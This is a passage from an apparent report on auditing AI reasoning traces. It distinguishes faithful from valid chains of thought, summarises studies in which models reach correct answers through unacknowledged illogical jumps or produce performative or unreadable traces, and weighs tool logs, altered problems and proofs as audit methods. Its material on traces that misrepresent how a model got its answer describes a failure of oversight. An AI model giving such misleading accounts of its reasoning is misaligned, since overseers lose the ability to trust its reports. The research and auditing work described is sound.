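Even a complete trace may not describe how a model reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on. Faithfulness is separate from validity, which requires that the steps justify the answer. If a model's parameters already encode 1,276 as the answer to the cake problem, the model could still write a correct count of the pieces before giving that number, and the trace would be valid but not faithful.

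*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) reported early examples of unfaithful traces in hard mathematics, using problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest. Leading models of the time sometimes reached the correct answer through a clearly illogical jump without acknowledging it anywhere in the text. This happened whether or not the models produced a long working text, and whether or not they were trained with reinforcement learning, so rewards for correct answers cannot be the only cause. An expert can spot such a jump and mark the solution down, but can't learn from the text what produced the answer instead.

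Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the steps in open models' traces had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. The researchers could remove half of the steps with little loss of accuracy. A flaw in a step with minimal effect might therefore have nothing to do with how the model got its answer.

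Puduppully and colleagues tested validity in a setting where a program can check each step. They trained small models with 124 million parameters on artificial word problems from the iGSM collection. Every training trace was correct and had no unnecessary steps.

In their main example, the task is to count the organs of all the manatees in a salt marsh and give the remainder after division by 23. Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). The number of manatees is 3 more than that, or 21, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees. Each manatee therefore has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which leaves a remainder of 16. Multiplying that by the number of manatees gives 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves a remainder of 14.

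A trace could mistakenly add the number of manatees, instead of the number of salivary glands, to the 18 ilea. Both numbers are 21, so the answer would still be 14. Someone who checked only the answer and the arithmetic would miss the mistake, but the checking program compares the quantities in each step with those the problem requires. The next table shows the results for models that had trained on problems of up to 15 operations.

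| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces that passed the checks of form and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 19 of 20 |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 200 of 256 |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 384 of 750 |

The 31.6% may overstate how often a human reader would find bad reasoning behind a correct answer. In 352 of the 750 invalid traces at the hardest level, the program could not parse the text, and a person might have understood some of it. The 384 traces that were well formed but used the wrong quantities or names are more clearly faulty. They accompany about 16% of the correct answers at that level.

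Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying these numbers directly to frontier models, and they did not measure faithfulness. The rise with difficulty still matters for audits, because research problems are also likely to go beyond what a model was trained on. A reader who has found a model's traces reliable on contest problems can't assume they are equally reliable on Tier 4 problems.

The same researchers trained other models on traces copied from unrelated problems. These models correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range, although every trace they generated belonged to a different problem. Most of the problems they solved were short. On problems with 15 operations, their accuracy fell to 20%, compared with 99% for models trained on the right traces. The models could solve easy problems without a relevant trace, but harder ones required useful intermediate work.

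Reasoning can be useful without being readable. When Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the first tenth of the sentences in the training traces, the models learned to generate scrambled passages too. They answered about as accurately as before, even though none of their traces was valid.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a co-author of the study, went further in Quanta Magazine, comparing a trace to words someone mumbles to jog their memory. His working hypothesis is that reasoning models do "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. If he is right, there is no clear distinction inside the model between deriving an answer and recalling it, so no trace could show one. Bubeck disagrees, saying that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would. He also dismisses some earlier negative results, from researchers at Apple, as products of a training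 quirk in obsolete models. Every researcher the magazine interviewed accepted that findings about small open models may not apply to the newest products.

### What traces still reveal

*Measuring AI Reasoning* treats unfaithful traces as a research problem, not a reason to stop reading traces. It asks anyone who uses traces as evidence to test whether they are faithful and report the result. Several studies suggest that traces are worth reading.

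*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) altered school-level word problems and worked out what answer the procedure described in each of 1,500 traces would give to the altered question. The procedure gave the right answer for 77.9% of traces that had originally ended in a right answer and 7.2% of those that had ended in a wrong one. Traces with right answers therefore usually described a method that worked beyond the original numbers, but this does not prove that the model used that method.

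*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy rises as a model receives more of a trace. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* examined open-weight models and found that the early reasoning on easier tasks is often performative: it reads like deliberation, but the model has in effect already settled on an answer. But passages containing words such as "wait" tended to reflect real uncertainty. This supports reading a trace for its changes of direction, which a short summary is likely to omit.

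A summary of a model's reasoning may not help people solve a problem. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) asked 559 people to solve ten logic problems like those used in law school admission. One group saw only an AI system's answer, another saw the full trace first, and a third saw a summary next to the answer. People who saw summaries solved the problems no better than those who saw only answers. The study also links people's overestimation more to how appealing they found the traces than to how much they trusted them. It did not test mathematicians reading work in their own field, where they have more than fluent prose to judge by.

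Models that act as judges have similar trouble. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B accepted more answers to factual questions after seeing the reasoning, mainly because it accepted wrong answers it had first rejected. A stronger judge made the opposite mistake on school mathematics, rejecting correct answers it had first accepted in 14% of cases.

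*ReasonOps* (2026) found that a trace can contain more information than a reader extracts. It labelled passages by their function, such as backtracking, and predicted from the sequence of labels alone whether the answer was correct. The predictions scored about 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the model that had written the trace reread it and judged its own answer, it scored only 0.51.

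Many of the audits' conclusions do not depend on seeing a model's hidden reasoning. Deep Think's argument about the snail was wrong as written, whatever its hidden text contained. Pantone could identify unintended numerical shortcuts in solutions to his problems, and First Proof's referees could reject a proof with a gap. But the reviewers of o3-mini-high needed the raw trace to say that the model had not written down any attempt to prove its conjecture, because a final solution without a proof would not have shown whether the model had attempted one earlier. Even a raw trace only partly supports claims about what a model could have proved or whether it remembered the answer.

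### Ways to make up for a missing trace

An agreement with the developer gives reviewers the most complete record. Ho and colleagues received only some of the traces, but a stricter agreement could let reviewers choose which runs to inspect. Reading the traces would also take a lot of time. Roytburg and colleagues found that average trace length on contest mathematics, science and logic questions ranged from 686 tokens for one model to 5,716 for another. FrontierMath allows up to a million tokens per attempt, and a trace of that length would take 50 hours to read, at three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute.

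Stronger models may also leave out more of what a reader needs. Roytburg and colleagues gave two weak models progressively longer portions of other models' traces and measured how often the weak models could finish the problem. The most accurate of the 12 models, gpt-oss-120b, ranked eleventh by how much its traces helped. But Kimi K2 Thinking, also among the most accurate, ranked first, and the overall negative correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was modest (−0.39). A specialist can fill in steps that a small language model cannot, but a reviewer from a neighbouring field might not be able to.

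Tool logs are much shorter and harder to embellish, provided that the surrounding software, not the model, records them. A search log could show whether GPT-5.4 Pro opened the 2011 preprint. A log of Python calls could show that a model counted the pieces of six small cakes and then immediately submitted 1,276, which would suggest extrapolation. But the model could still have found a proof between the last calculation and the submission, and the log wouldn't show whether it used a theorem it remembered.

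Follow-up questions are easy to ask, but a model's answer to "How did you find this?" is newly generated text that may not match the earlier run. Deep Think's corrected citation for the stack-sorting formula helped the evaluators check the formula, but they still couldn't tell from it whether the model had known the paper at the start. Follow-ups are more useful for testing whether a model can supply a missing step than for learning why the step was missing.

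Altered problems test what a model can do without relying on its explanation of its reasoning. For example, 50 straight cuts can divide a cake into at most 1,276 pieces, and 51 cuts can make 1,327. A model that remembered only the number 1,276 would fail the 51-cut version, but one that had extended the pattern would pass. A better test changes the problem so that the pattern no longer holds. If ten of the 50 cuts are parallel and all other pairs still cross inside the cake at separate points, those ten cuts lose their 45 crossings with one another, so the cake has 1,276 − 45 = 1,231 pieces. Making that adjustment requires understanding why each crossing adds a piece, not just knowing the formula.

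Passing such a test is more informative than failing it. *Detection Is Not Enough* also used altered questions to test individual traces, and rejected 83.6% of those with wrong answers but also 45.5% of those with correct ones. If half the traces in a set were correct, passing would raise the probability that a trace was correct from 50% to about 77%, while failing would lower it only to about 35%. So an auditor should not conclude from one failed variation that the original answer was a guess. These figures come from school problems, and research problems are much harder to alter without changing their difficulty.

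Altering a problem can also reveal habits that don't show in the original. The iGSM models almost never calculated unnecessary quantities, which looked like evidence of planning. Puduppully and colleagues then changed only the quantity each problem asked for. Among correct answers to 20-operation problems, the share with unnecessary calculations rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% when the problems contained more irrelevant information. Most of the extra steps led towards the quantity in the original question. The models had apparently learned which quantities questions usually ask for, and the original test could not distinguish this from planning.

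Reviewers who require a proof don't have to infer whether an argument exists. Epoch AI considers this an advantage of the IMO over FrontierMath, but notes that the contest offers only six problems a year and grading them takes a lot of work. A proof checker such as Lean reduces that work when someone can state the problem formally. Neither a written proof nor a formal check shows where the argument came from, as First Proof's referees found when they passed a solution that followed a published paper line by line. A proof requested today also can't establish how a model reached an answer last year, because the model may find the proof only when asked.
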